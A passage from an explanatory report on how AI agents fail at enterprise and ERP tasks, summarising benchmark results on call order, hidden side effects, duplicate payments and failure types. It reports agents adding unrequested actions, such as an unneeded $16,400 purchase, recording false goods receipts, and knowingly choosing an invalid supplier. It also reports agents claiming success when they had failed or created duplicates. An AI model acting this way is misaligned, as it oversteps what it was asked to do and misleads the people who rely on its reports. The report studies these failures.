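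Early changes were also linked to failure in their τ²-bench test runs, where 34.5% of failed runs contained an apparent change before the agent had looked up any details, compared with 9.3% of successful ones. The labels behind these figures were rough, and one category mixed real changes, such as restarting a phone, with harmless checks of whether it could send picture messages. A separate, more precise check of 359 retail runs found that 21 of the 265 successful ones had broken at least one of five rules. These 21 may be cases of corrupt success, in which a run scores as a success although the agent broke a required procedure.

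### Repeated and added steps

Agents sometimes repeat a step because they lose track of what they have already done. *HINTBench* lists duplicate execution as one consequence, as with the customer in CRM-Agent-Bench who ended up with two transactions. Whether a repeated step counts as a failure depends on the tool. Fabrikam loses only a few seconds if an agent looks up the Contoso invoice twice, but it loses 40,500 if the agent pays the invoice twice, at least until it can recover the money.

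Automatic tests sometimes get this distinction wrong. One manual that Anand and colleagues used comes from a fan wiki for a video game about working as a doctor. Some of the generated checks allowed the agent to run a mineral test only once, although the manual contained no such limit. The researchers removed those checks, but considered the same limit necessary for giving medicine and performing surgery.

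An added step is one that neither the user requested nor the procedure required. In an example from *HINTBench*, a user asks which laptop is most suitable and the agent orders one. The order might be valid, with the right model and delivery address, but the user had only asked for advice.

An agent can also add an unwanted step because it appears in a manual. In another of the medical tasks, the manual's procedure is for the doctor to run vitamin and mineral tests and then give the patient suitable food, but the user asks only for a diagnosis, so the correct run ends after the tests. Similarly, an agent in a firm might follow a written procedure all the way from purchase request to payment when the manager only wanted to know whether the budget would cover five machines.

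### Stopping too soon

Garigipati and colleagues studied how reliably agents carry out a procedure and how long the procedure can get before they fail. Their example is from mobile networks, where an operator assigns an internet address to each device. The agent had to authorise a device, look up its fixed address and record the address in a registry. It also had tools for allocating a new address, which it had to avoid using because the device already had one.

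They compared four ways of executing the procedure:

- The agent has the procedure in its standing instructions and makes the three calls itself.
- The agent first retrieves the procedure from a database, then makes the calls.
- The user's request contains the procedure, and the agent makes the calls.
- The agent calls a single tool, which carries out the whole procedure in ordinary code.

Four Qwen models each ran the task 50 times with each method. The single tool produced the most correct runs and the shortest delays, and retrieving the procedure from a database was slowest. The three larger models did well with every method. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often repeated calls, stopped early or used tools from outside the procedure. It sometimes called even the single tool more than once.

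No model made all the right calls in the wrong order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the procedure had only three steps and an agent has to find the address before it can record it. Garigipati and colleagues also sorted failed runs into five narrow categories: wrong tool, duplicate tool, premature stop, wrong order and no tool calls. "Wrong order" applies only if the run contains every required call, and "premature stop" only if the calls match the procedure up to the point where the agent stops. An agent that authorised the device, skipped the lookup and went straight to the registry would not fit neatly into any of the five. In a purchase, the equivalent is ordering and paying with no goods receipt in between, which is one of the most worrying failures.

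In a second experiment, the agents had 100 tools, each of which returned one measure of a network's health. They had to call between 5 and 50 of them in a set order, with 30 runs for each length and model. The 9-billion and 35-billion-parameter models got much worse by 20 steps, and the larger one declined faster. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at tool calling but uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, stayed close to perfect up to 30 steps, then got substantially worse by 50. As the procedures got longer, most failures came from agents stopping too early.

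These step counts probably don't apply to the strongest current models, since all the models tested were fairly small. The calls were also independent lookups, so a harmless swap in their order would have counted as a failure. The tendency to leave work unfinished is more likely to apply to stronger models. In CRM-Agent-Bench, missing or unsuccessful calls were the most common failure even for much stronger models.

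An agent can also skip a step in the middle of a task and carry on. In retail task 103 from τ²-bench, the customer wanted to return a bookshelf and a puzzle from one order and a backpack from another, and to change the address and one item on a third. Huang and colleagues compared two runs by GPT-4.1 with the same settings. At step 12, the agent requested the return of the bookshelf and puzzle in the successful run, but only looked up their order in the failed run. In the failed run, it then changed the address and the item correctly but never requested the return. It broke no precedence rule and made only changes the customer had asked for, so detecting the failure requires checking that the return eventually happens.

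### What happens when the system enforces the order

Software can reject a call that comes too early and report which step is missing. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a checker in a test of 200 tasks. The checker enforces twelve types of rule, covering the number of calls, their order and combination, their parameters, and the form of the final answer. The average task involves seven of these types. In one history question, for instance, the agent must call a tool that identifies philosophers before it calls one that looks up historical figures, and it may use the philosopher tool only once. If the agent calls the historical figures tool first, the checker rejects the call and reports which tool must come before it.

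Ye and colleagues report a solve rate, which counts runs where the agent finishes the task and corrects any violations along the way, and a perfect solve rate, which counts only runs where it never breaks a rule. The table gives both rates, averaged over three runs, for the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before acting.

| Model | Solve rate (%) | Perfect solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
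| GPT-5.2 | 24.50 | 18.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.83 | 16.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.17 | 14.83 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.33 | 14.83 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.83 | 10.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.33 | 10.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.00 | 9.00 |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.83 | 8.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.33 | 7.67 |

The low scores come mostly from errors other than ordering. The models most often broke the limits on the number of calls and the rules for the final answer. Half the tasks have parts that depend on one another, and Ye and colleagues added ordering rules to only some of these. The test also predates stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

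GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6 but struggled to recover once it had broken one. Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations after feedback, the highest rate of any model, while o3 corrected only 18.57%. Clear feedback did not always help. The checker's feedback to Seed-2.0-Pro was to call certain tools together. The model's reasoning was that it had already called one of them, so it did not follow the instruction and never got the information it needed.

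Opus 4.6's ability to recover is useful if the business software rejects calls that come too early. If the software accepts them, the agent gets no feedback to act on, and the first wrong call may already have sent a payment. The perfect solve rate is then the more relevant score.

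## How does one action set off effects the agent did not intend?

An agent can make the right tool call at the right time and still change records it didn't intend to change. Enterprise software responds to changes in its records by making further changes, which are often missing from the tool result.

### Software that acts by itself

A business rule is a small program that runs when a record changes and a condition is met. For example, a rule might recalculate an incident's priority whenever someone edits its urgency. A workflow is an automated process that can involve several steps and systems. A replenishment rule orders more stock when an item falls below a set minimum. If an agent at Fabrikam wrongly records that a box of drill bits has left the warehouse, the ERP system may order another box.

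These reactions can form chains. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, wrote 25 rules for a live ServiceNow system, four of which run one after another. Suppose an internal request has one line, for three units at 300 each, and an agent changes the quantity to four:

1. A rule multiplies quantity by unit cost, so the line total rises from 900 to 1,200.
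2. The line total is now above 1,000, so another rule copies it into the request as the total amount.
3. The request's total is now above 1,000, so a third rule sets the request's status to "approved".
4. The new status makes a fourth rule create an approval record.

The agent changed one number, and as a result the request was approved without review. Mishra and colleagues designed these rules for a test, and few firms would approve a request because it is expensive. But long chains of effects also occur in less artificial settings. In one example from *World of Workflows*, a single update produced 88 logged changes across four tables.

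### What agents miss in World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* is the most detailed test of this problem. It uses a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, some of which the researchers added as traps. In one trap, an agent must assign two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. That change starts another workflow, which takes away any equipment above the new level. The agent sees only that its call succeeded, so it assigns the second item, which the user is no longer cleared to have.

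In 50 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, agents carry out a job of about 13 actions while obeying a stated constraint, such as never giving a user more than three active incidents. Four models did these 50 tasks twice, first with only the ordinary tool results and then with an added log of every relevant database change that followed each action.

| Model | Completed, tool results only (%) | Completed with no violation, tool results only (%) | Completed, with change log (%) | Completed with no violation, with change log (%) |
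|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

Each of the 50 tasks is 2% of the total, so small differences between models mean little. The tasks are also variations on only ten templates. Still, the log helped every model, and agents without it broke a constraint in most of the tasks they completed.

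Even with the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a constraint in 14 of the 29 tasks it completed. Agents lost track of records that changed several times, and they generally did not try to undo a violation. No model correctly identified the tasks that were impossible to complete within the constraints, even though the prompt told models to report them. The log also doubled Sonnet's cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60. Many firms restrict access to such logs.

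In another 50 tasks, models read a finished run and had to name the broken constraint and the action responsible. Accuracy was 4–6% with tool results alone and 24–42% with the log. Models could often find a single side effect once they had the log, which raised accuracy from 10–20% to 70–80% on runs with only one violation.

The remaining 134 tasks tested prediction. In half of them, the model received a series of tool calls and had to predict every resulting database change. The score was the number of changes that appeared in both the prediction and the log, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, if a model predicts four changes, the system makes six, and three are the same, the score is 3/7, or 43%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. In the other half, the models received the changes and had to infer the calls. They identified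 the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole call right in only 18% to 28% of cases.

The prediction scores are low partly because the models did not see the starting records, which some changes depend on. Newer models may do better, but no model can work out a firm's private rules from general knowledge. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented tables and rules. Without the rules, four leading models scored about 10% on a similar measure. They did fairly well on effects that follow from a table's structure, such as default values, but missed almost all the chains of effects. They scored 38% to 42% with the relevant rules in the prompt, and 30% to 32% when they had to look the rules up themselves, which an agent can do only if the firm lets it read them.

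Firms also change their rules. Mishra and colleagues let agents experiment with their system and write down the rules they inferred, then modified one rule, added another and removed a third. All three models they tested learned the modified rule and the new one, but none dropped the removed rule, even though each had made the edit that used to trigger it and had seen nothing happen. An agent like this could keep relying on an automatic check that the firm has switched off.

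### Early decisions that limit later ones

An action can also have unintended effects weeks later, even when no hidden rule is involved. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a simulated cereal manufacturer. (This is a different test from ERP-Bench, which uses Odoo.) In each of six rounds of 30 simulated days, the agent decides on prices, production, purchasing, marketing and finance for 12 products.

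In Zhang and colleagues' ERPBench, a low price attracts customers, but the company can sell only what it has made and stocked. Production needs raw materials, which suppliers take time to deliver. An agent that buys too little in the first round may therefore have idle machines in the second and too little cash in the third. But the researchers mainly report the company's value after the sixth round, so their results don't show how much of a poor outcome came from an early mistake.

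The effect of a decision also depends on competitors. Each model played the same 100 problems against five fixed, rule-based opponents and then against the other five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest average company value against the rule-based opponents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest against the other models. The same model came first in both settings on only 21 problems.

If an agent's plan is not feasible, the simulator repairs it or reduces a number to the allowed range, then continues. In the logs of 7,200 decision rounds, the simulator skipped 3,761 production items for lack of capacity or materials and reduced 118 production quantities, and agents requested unavailable investments 355 times. In another 275 cases, the simulator used a default decision because the model's own was missing or malformed.

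The final company value does not reflect these repairs. Two companies can be worth the same even if one agent planned well and the other depended on the simulator to discard the bad parts of its plan. The default decisions are the clearest problem, since the model gets credit for a choice it did not make. A skipped production item may just mean that the agent planned more production than the factory had capacity for, but a real ERP system might accept an impossible production order, and a replenishment rule might then buy the materials for it.

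### Repeating a call that already worked

Suppose an agent at Fabrikam sends Contoso a payment of 40,500 and the call times out because no reply arrives in time. The payment may have failed, may still be on its way, or may have gone through, and the agent gets the same timeout in all three cases.

An agent can safely retry a call if the call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing more. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, because the status is the same after the second call. Creating a payment normally isn't, but a system can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended operation. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the original result instead of paying again.

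Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice leads to. For the Contoso payment, the number of payments would be:

| Agent's next step | First attempt failed | First attempt still on its way | First attempt succeeded but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a request has no idempotency key, an agent can check the records before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this approach by injecting faults into six simulated services, including billing and email. When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing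 and retried before the original request arrived.

Li proves that an agent cannot rule out creating a duplicate, however many times it checks the records before retrying. Suppose a call times out at time t₀, and changes become visible in the records after a lag of λ. If the first attempt has failed, an agent that always finishes the job within a time T of the timeout must resend the request by t₀ + T. Now suppose the first attempt is only delayed and takes effect at t₀ + δ, where δ > T + λ. Every check the agent makes before then comes back empty, exactly as if the attempt had failed. So the agent resends the request, and the original creates a duplicate when it arrives.

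Waiting before the check works if the longest possible delay is short and known. Waiting two minutes prevented duplicates in 99% of runs when every delayed request took 90 seconds, but even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Idempotency keys worked better, even without a wait. When every call that changed data accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

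The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request created a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a way to compute a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The agent then has to store that key, because even a small change to the payment's description would produce a different one.

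Agents can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues added an invalid key to the prompt, alongside the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases when they called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, and the test covered only four software tasks, so this may not be a common weakness.

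Sometimes the model cannot prevent a duplicate action. Many programs automatically resend a request that times out, without telling the model. In Li's test, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when requests were resent this way. Li also tested a fault in which the network delivered one request twice. The agent saw an ordinary success message, and the strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs.

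Li caused these faults on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often duplicates happen in real firms. But in 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which suggests that people could easily miss duplicates.

### Why reversing an entry does not delete it

If Fabrikam pays Contoso twice, it needs a compensating action, which is a later entry that reverses an earlier one, like the reverse entries that ERPNext adds when a user cancels a transaction. Here Contoso returns the money on Thursday:

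| Day | Entry | Amount | Total paid to Contoso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Payment | 40,500 | 40,500 |
| Monday | Duplicate payment | 40,500 | 81,000 |
| Thursday | Refund | −40,500 | 40,500 |

The total is correct again, but all three entries stay in the accounts, and Fabrikam was short of 40,500 for three days. If the month ended on Wednesday, that month's accounts would still show both payments. The run counts as a failure because, in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged". Li therefore counts both how many times an action took effect and how many of those effects remain at the end, which here would be two and one.

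A compensating action can also go wrong, for example if an agent refunds the wrong charge. Side effects make reversal harder. Suppose the agent notices its mistake in the request from Mishra and colleagues' system and sets the quantity back to three. The line total returns to 900. But the rule that updates the request's total runs only when the line total is above 1,000, so the request keeps its total of 1,200, its "approved" status and its approval record. To undo the change fully, the agent would have to know which rules had run and reverse each of their effects.

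## How often, and in what ways, do agents fail at ERP tasks?

The most detailed count of agents' failures in ERP software comes from ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks that Rana and Ivanov built in Odoo 19. It is unrelated to ERPBench, the cereal-market simulation by Zhang and colleagues. In a typical task, customers have ordered more than the company has in stock, and the agent must decide what to buy and what to build, then create the orders. Some tasks also require it to reject orders that break company policy, send invoices, or fix a plan after a supplier cancels or an assembly line goes down. A task takes more than 100 steps, according to the project's web page, *ERP-Bench* (Ivanov and Rana, 2026).

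### A small task and its traps

One of the easiest tasks concerns a company that sells sound privacy panels for $442.85 each. Four customers want 32 panels in all, with deadlines between six and eight days away, and the warehouse holds 27. The company can't make panels itself, so it has to buy at least five. It also requires a margin of at least 28.7% on newly bought panels, which means paying no more than about $315.75 each on average. The agent finds four offers in Odoo:

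| Offer | Delivery time | Minimum order | Unit price | Margin | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express Air | 3 days | 3 | $380.63 | 14.0% | Margin too low |
| Priority Shuttle | 6 days | 11 | $278.72 | 37.1% | None |
| Scheduled Freight | 12 days | 9 | $253.30 | 42.8% | Too late |
| Bulk Container | 18 days | 18 | $143.53 | 67.6% | Too late |

Only Express Air can deliver an order of just five panels on time, but its price breaks the margin rule. So the agent has to buy 11 panels from Priority Shuttle, six more than it needs. It then has to confirm four sales orders with the right quantities, prices and dates, and a purchase order that names the sales orders it serves. Harder tasks add factory lines with limited capacity, parts that the company must build before the final product, and dozens of customers.

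### How a solver generates the task and its checker

Rana and Ivanov did not write the tasks one by one. Ten freelance ERP specialists described how firms handle such orders, in about 20 hours of interviews and another 20 hours of review. The researchers turned this into 29 patterns. Each pattern is a mathematical model with decisions (such as how many panels to buy from each supplier), rules that the decisions must obey, and usually a quantity to minimise. Their procedure, Anchor, turns a pattern into a task in three steps:

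1. It draws the customers, quantities, deadlines, stock levels and prices at random from set ranges.
2. A program called a constraint solver looks for the best plan that obeys every rule. If it finds no valid plan, Anchor discards the draw. Anchor discarded 732 draws on the way to 300 tasks.
3. From the solved model, Anchor generates the written instruction, the starting database, a script that carries out the solver's plan, and the checker that grades the agent's final records.

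The instruction and the checker therefore follow from the same rules, whereas they can disagree when people write them separately. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. On all 300 ERP-Bench tasks, doing nothing scored zero and the solver's plan received full marks. No agent beat the solver's best plan while obeying every rule, a result that would have suggested a flaw in the checker. But these safeguards can't detect a mistake in the model itself. If the specialists forgot a rule, it would be missing from the instruction, the solution and the checker.

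The checker applies an average of 84 checks per task and combines them into a score R between 0 and 100. Let c be the percentage of constraint checks that the agent passed, o the quality of its plan compared with the best one, and h the percentage of passed checks on record-keeping, such as whether a purchase order names the sales order it serves. Then:

- R = 0.25c if the agent broke any constraint.
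- R = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if it broke none, so that c = 100.

An agent that passes 95% of the constraint checks therefore scores less than 24. In tasks that minimise spending, o falls exponentially with overspending. An agent that obeys every rule but spends 10% too much gets o = 100 × e^(−5 × 0.1), or about 61, and a total of about 76 if its record-keeping is perfect. The checker takes prices from the suppliers' offers, so an agent can't improve its score by typing a lower price into the order. In tasks that involve screening orders or repairing a plan, an agent scores zero if it leaves the relevant records unchanged.

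### Results with code, browser and screen

Rana and Ivanov compared the code, browser and screen harnesses on the same tasks. In the browser harness, the agent received a text description of each web page but no screenshots. Each attempt was limited to an hour and 400 turns, and each model had five attempts per task.

This produced 16,159 trials. Rana and Ivanov stopped two configurations early, GLM-5V-Turbo and Kimi K2.5 with the screen harness, because neither had solved anything after more than 500 trials. The ten complete configurations account for 15,000 trials:

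| Harness | Model | All constraints met (%) | Full marks (%) | Solved at least once in five attempts, pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-5.5 | 59.2 | 36.5 | 73.0 |
| Code | GLM-5.1 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 60.7 |
| Code | Kimi K2.5 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 20.3 |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.1 | 27.3 | 44.3 |
| Browser | GPT-5.5 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser | GLM-5.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
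| Browser | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Screen | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.0 | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| Screen | GPT-5.5 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 16.7 |

Across the 15,000 trials, agents met every hard constraint in 25.9% and reached the best possible result in 17.4%. These averages give weak and strong configurations the same weight, so a different choice of models would change them. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with code, broke at least one constraint in about four in ten attempts.

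When agents obeyed all the rules, their plans scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for quality, and about two-thirds of the plans were optimal. So most of the lost marks came from breaking explicit rules rather than from choosing valid but expensive plans. Breaking rules is also more worrying for a firm, since missing a customer's deadline may lose the customer, which is worse than an order that costs 3% too much.

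The pass@5 figures make agents look more reliable than they are. GPT-5.5 with code solved 73.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but an average attempt succeeded only 43.4% of the time. (A pass evidently allows slightly less than full marks, since GPT-5.5 earned full marks in only 36.5% of attempts.) Each attempt in the test starts with a fresh copy of the database, whereas a firm's agent has only one database, and a failed first attempt can leave wrong orders in it.

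Code was also the cheapest harness. GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task with code, $17.65 with the browser and $16.25 with the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.37 with code, $76.88 with the browser and $32.71 with the screen.

The harness affected some models' success much more than others'. Opus 4.7 met all constraints almost as often in the browser as with code, but GPT-5.5 fell from 59.2% with code to 12.7% in the browser, and GLM-5.1 from 45.7% to 2.8%. Technical breakdowns explain little of this. The checker left no readable score in 154 of GPT-5.5's 1,500 browser trials, which the researchers counted as failures, but excluding these trials would raise its rate only to about 14%. Rana and Ivanov warn that the harnesses differ in more than their interface, so the comparison is between whole systems. For example, an agent with code can calculate a production plan in a script, but the other two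 harnesses offer no tool for this.

A second ERP product gives a different picture of the browser. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* includes a test of 207 tasks in ERPNext, which compares agents that use a command line and the API with agents that use a browser:

| Model | Command line, solved (%) | Browser, solved (%) | Command line, cost per task | Browser, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
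| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 81.6 | $0.72 | $6.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 65.2 | $0.10 | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 72.5 | $0.24 | $0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.6 | 61.8 | $0.46 | $3.63 |

Here browser agents did better with two models and worse with two, though they always cost more. Most of these tasks take only a few API calls, so a browser agent has fewer forms to fill in and fewer chances to make a mistake than in ERP-Bench. The browser harness here also provided screenshots, while ERP-Bench's did not. The large gap for GPT-5.5 in ERP-Bench may therefore be due partly to its long tasks and partly to its harness.

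The ERPNext checker confirms that the requested change exists, but doesn't check whether anything else changed. A separate audit of the requests that changed data found few unintended changes with either harness. Agents that could keep notes between tasks also recorded pitfalls in the software that produce no error. For example, the setting so_required sounds as though it makes a sales order mandatory, but switching it on allows invoices without one.

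### Why harder tasks fail more often

In ERP-Bench, pass@5 fell from 70.5% on easy tasks to 22.3% on hard ones when agents used code, from 46.5% to 7.7% when they used the browser, and from 56.0% to 9.5% when they used the screen. Across all harnesses, agents met every constraint in 41.5% of single attempts on easy tasks, 25.1% on medium tasks and 11.4% on hard tasks.

Part of the fall comes from the number of checks, which averages 56 for easy tasks and 123 for hard ones. If an agent passed each check with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it would pass all of them in 57% of easy tasks but only 29% of hard ones. Real checks are not independent, because one wrong date can fail several at once, but even an agent that rarely makes mistakes is more likely to fail a task with more checks.

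Hard tasks also require more coordination. The features most closely associated with failure were the numbers of machines or production lines, manufacturing orders, purchase orders and suppliers. Tasks were slightly easier when more of the customers' orders were already in the system, since the agent had fewer to create.

### Which rules the agents broke

Rana and Ivanov sorted the failed trials by the rules the agents broke. The table covers only trials with a readable score, and each percentage is a share of those failed trials.

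| Kind of rule broken | Code (%) | Browser (%) | Screen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: supplies, production or deliveries come too late | 68.9 | 87.2 | 90.5 |
| Sourcing: supplier, price, order size or margin | 42.8 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Record-keeping and status: links, confirmations, invoices, unrelated records | 38.0 | 78.5 | 69.1 |
| Manufacturing: parts, production lines or capacity | 35.0 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
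| Demand and sales: customer orders missing, unconfirmed or wrongly priced | 13.1 | 66.0 | 47.4 |
| Number of failed trials | 3,482 | 5,062 | 3,395 |

The categories overlap, so the percentages in each column add up to far more than 100. For example, a single missing purchase order can leave a customer without goods, cause a missed deadline and leave a production order without parts.

Agents with code rarely made mistakes when entering sales orders. They failed later, when planning the supplies. Browser agents often failed earlier, by leaving a blank line in a sales order or not confirming an order. These early failures probably explain why browser agents broke fewer manufacturing rules, since some of those rules apply only after an agent has created a production order.

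The column for code probably makes the code harness look slightly better than it is, because it includes only 547 of the 1,500 attempts by Kimi K2.5, the weakest model with code. The detailed records for the rest were missing.

Timing failures are the most common type for code and screen agents, but they don't show how often agents made calls in the wrong order. The checker examines the final records, so it can detect that a delivery date falls after a deadline but not the cause. The agent may have scheduled production too early, picked a slow supplier, typed the wrong date or forgotten an order. Someone has to read the trace to find out which.

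### Three failed runs

Rana and Ivanov published excerpts from three failed runs, one per harness, which they drew at random from the failures with a readable score.

**Production before the parts could arrive.** GLM-5.1, working with code, correctly worked out that the company needed 64 more finished units. Each unit contains a subassembly, which the factory has to build first from purchased components. The run went as follows:

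1. The agent planned nine sales orders, one manufacturing order for the finished units, another for the subassemblies and eight purchase orders for components, and scheduled production for the start of the period.
2. It confirmed the purchase orders and immediately recorded the components as received, although the suppliers could not have delivered them yet.
3. The manufacturing orders turned out to be invalid, so it cancelled both and created two new ones.
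4. It kept the confirmed purchase orders, which still named the cancelled manufacturing orders, and edited them to name the new ones.

The agent should have started with the suppliers' delivery times. Those times and the stock of components determine the earliest day the factory can build the subassemblies, which must be done before final assembly. It should then have confirmed purchase orders that named the right manufacturing orders, and recorded each receipt only once the goods could have arrived. When it cancelled the manufacturing orders, it should also have cancelled and recreated the purchase orders that depended on them.

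Entering false receipts is the most serious step. At Fabrikam, this would be like recording five machines as received while they were still at Contoso's factory. The three-way match would then pass, and Fabrikam could pay for machines it didn't have.

**An agent kept working after a sales order broke.** GPT-5.5 was using the browser to enter an order of 17 units for a customer called Flint Arena. When it clicked on the product, Odoo showed a blank line. The agent noticed that the selection seemed to have failed and guessed that the menu had closed by itself. It continued without checking whether Odoo had saved the customer, product, quantity, price and date.

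Later in the same run, the agent compared suppliers and noted that Conduit "has a late arrival that makes it invalid". It filled in a purchase from Conduit anyway, apparently for 84 units at $2,103.88 each, or about $177,000 in all.

After the blank line, the agent should have reopened the sales order and confirmed that it contained 17 units at list price with the correct due date before creating the remaining orders. It should also have ruled out Conduit once it saw the delivery date, and either bought from a faster supplier or had the factory build the units, even at a higher cost.

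**The agent made a purchase after finding enough stock.** In the third run, GPT-5.5 with the screen harness had to review several draft orders, accept those that met company policy and cancel the others. It correctly found that only one order, S00010, qualified and that the warehouse had enough stock to cover it.

The agent should have confirmed S00010, cancelled the other drafts and stopped. Instead, it considered whether the task required a purchase order, and whether to create one for zero units. It then decided to order 19 units from Cipher Solutions at an expected price of $865.41 each, reasoning that this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important". The form showed a price of $800.54, and the total didn't change when the agent changed the quantity. The agent still confirmed the purchase order, and its final message listed the order as a step taken for traceability.

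At the expected price, the company would have spent about $16,400 on goods it didn't need. The agent mentioned the purchase in its final message, so an attentive manager could have cancelled it. But the agent described it as a routine part of the job.

All three runs failed the same two timing checks. One compares the dates on purchase orders with the suppliers' delivery times, and the other tests whether supplies arrive in time for the orders that need them. Only GLM-5.1 clearly acted out of sequence. In the browser run, the agent knowingly chose a late supplier, and in the screening task it added an unnecessary order. Three runs are far too few to estimate how common each cause is, but because the runs failed for different reasons, the 68.9%, 87.2% and 90.5% cannot be read as rates of sequencing failure.

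### An earlier study in Odoo

Before it published ERP-Bench, Agentic Labs published a smaller study of coding agents. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo 19 and gave the agent a command line, a database login and basic examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual. In one task, one customer wanted 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days and another wanted 30 within 10 days. The agent had to allocate stock and arrange production while keeping a margin of at least 25%.

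Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating an order for one or two customers or choosing the cheapest supplier. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were then tested on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. As the number of decisions and rules grew, the agents first failed to find the cheapest plan and then began to break rules. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Sonnet 4.5's or better, but it made more faulty API calls and scored lower overall.

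The study is too small to give useful failure rates, but it describes errors that the categories in ERP-Bench don't distinguish:

- **A crude shortcut in code.** A policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a filter that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name. The filter would accept a foreign firm with the right name and reject an American firm with the wrong one.
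- **An invented fact.** The agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed that such boards must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location with that name and found nothing. It concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse.
- **A forgotten rule.** A policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, and the agent scheduled separate days. In purchasing tasks, agents looked up margin and delivery rules correctly and then failed to apply them.

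The fridge error resembles the one with incident INC_051 in EntCollabBench, where an agent also treated an empty search result as proof that something didn't exist. Both searches worked as designed, so the agents received no warning.

Agents almost always reported success, even when they had failed. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback: Odoo returns an error for a misspelt field name, but not for a purchase from the wrong country. They also suggest that training on programming tasks teaches models to assume that a task has been done correctly if the code runs. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

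### What the numbers leave out

ERP-Bench covers one ERP product, Odoo, with fixed settings. An agent that is good at Odoo's forms and API might do worse in a system with different screens and more approval steps, or better in one that rejects more mistakes. The tasks also leave out negotiation and asking a person for help, so an agent that would have asked a manager about the Cipher Solutions order could not do so.

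The instructions are clearer than many that employees receive. They state the limits and goals that a fair test needs, while a real manager might just write "make sure the Flint order goes out on time". This probably makes the test easier than real work, but the marking may be harsher, because the checker removes most of the marks for a single broken rule, even when an employee could fix the mistake in a minute. Some researchers also dispute the choice to grade only the final records.

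As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published ERP-Bench results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or other recent models, so the 59.2% is not a reliable measure of what agents can do now. Tests on related business tasks give only a rough idea of current performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on tasks in HR, IT service, customer service and other business systems, and graded the final state of the database. In July, Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, only four percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5.

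Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports scores on a private test of manufacturing decisions that uses scattered evidence from factories, engineers and suppliers. Muse Wonder ranks first with 27.8%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 19.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 19.5%. The tasks are not from ERP-Bench and outsiders can't inspect them, but the scores suggest that planning from incomplete business information remains hard for very recent models.

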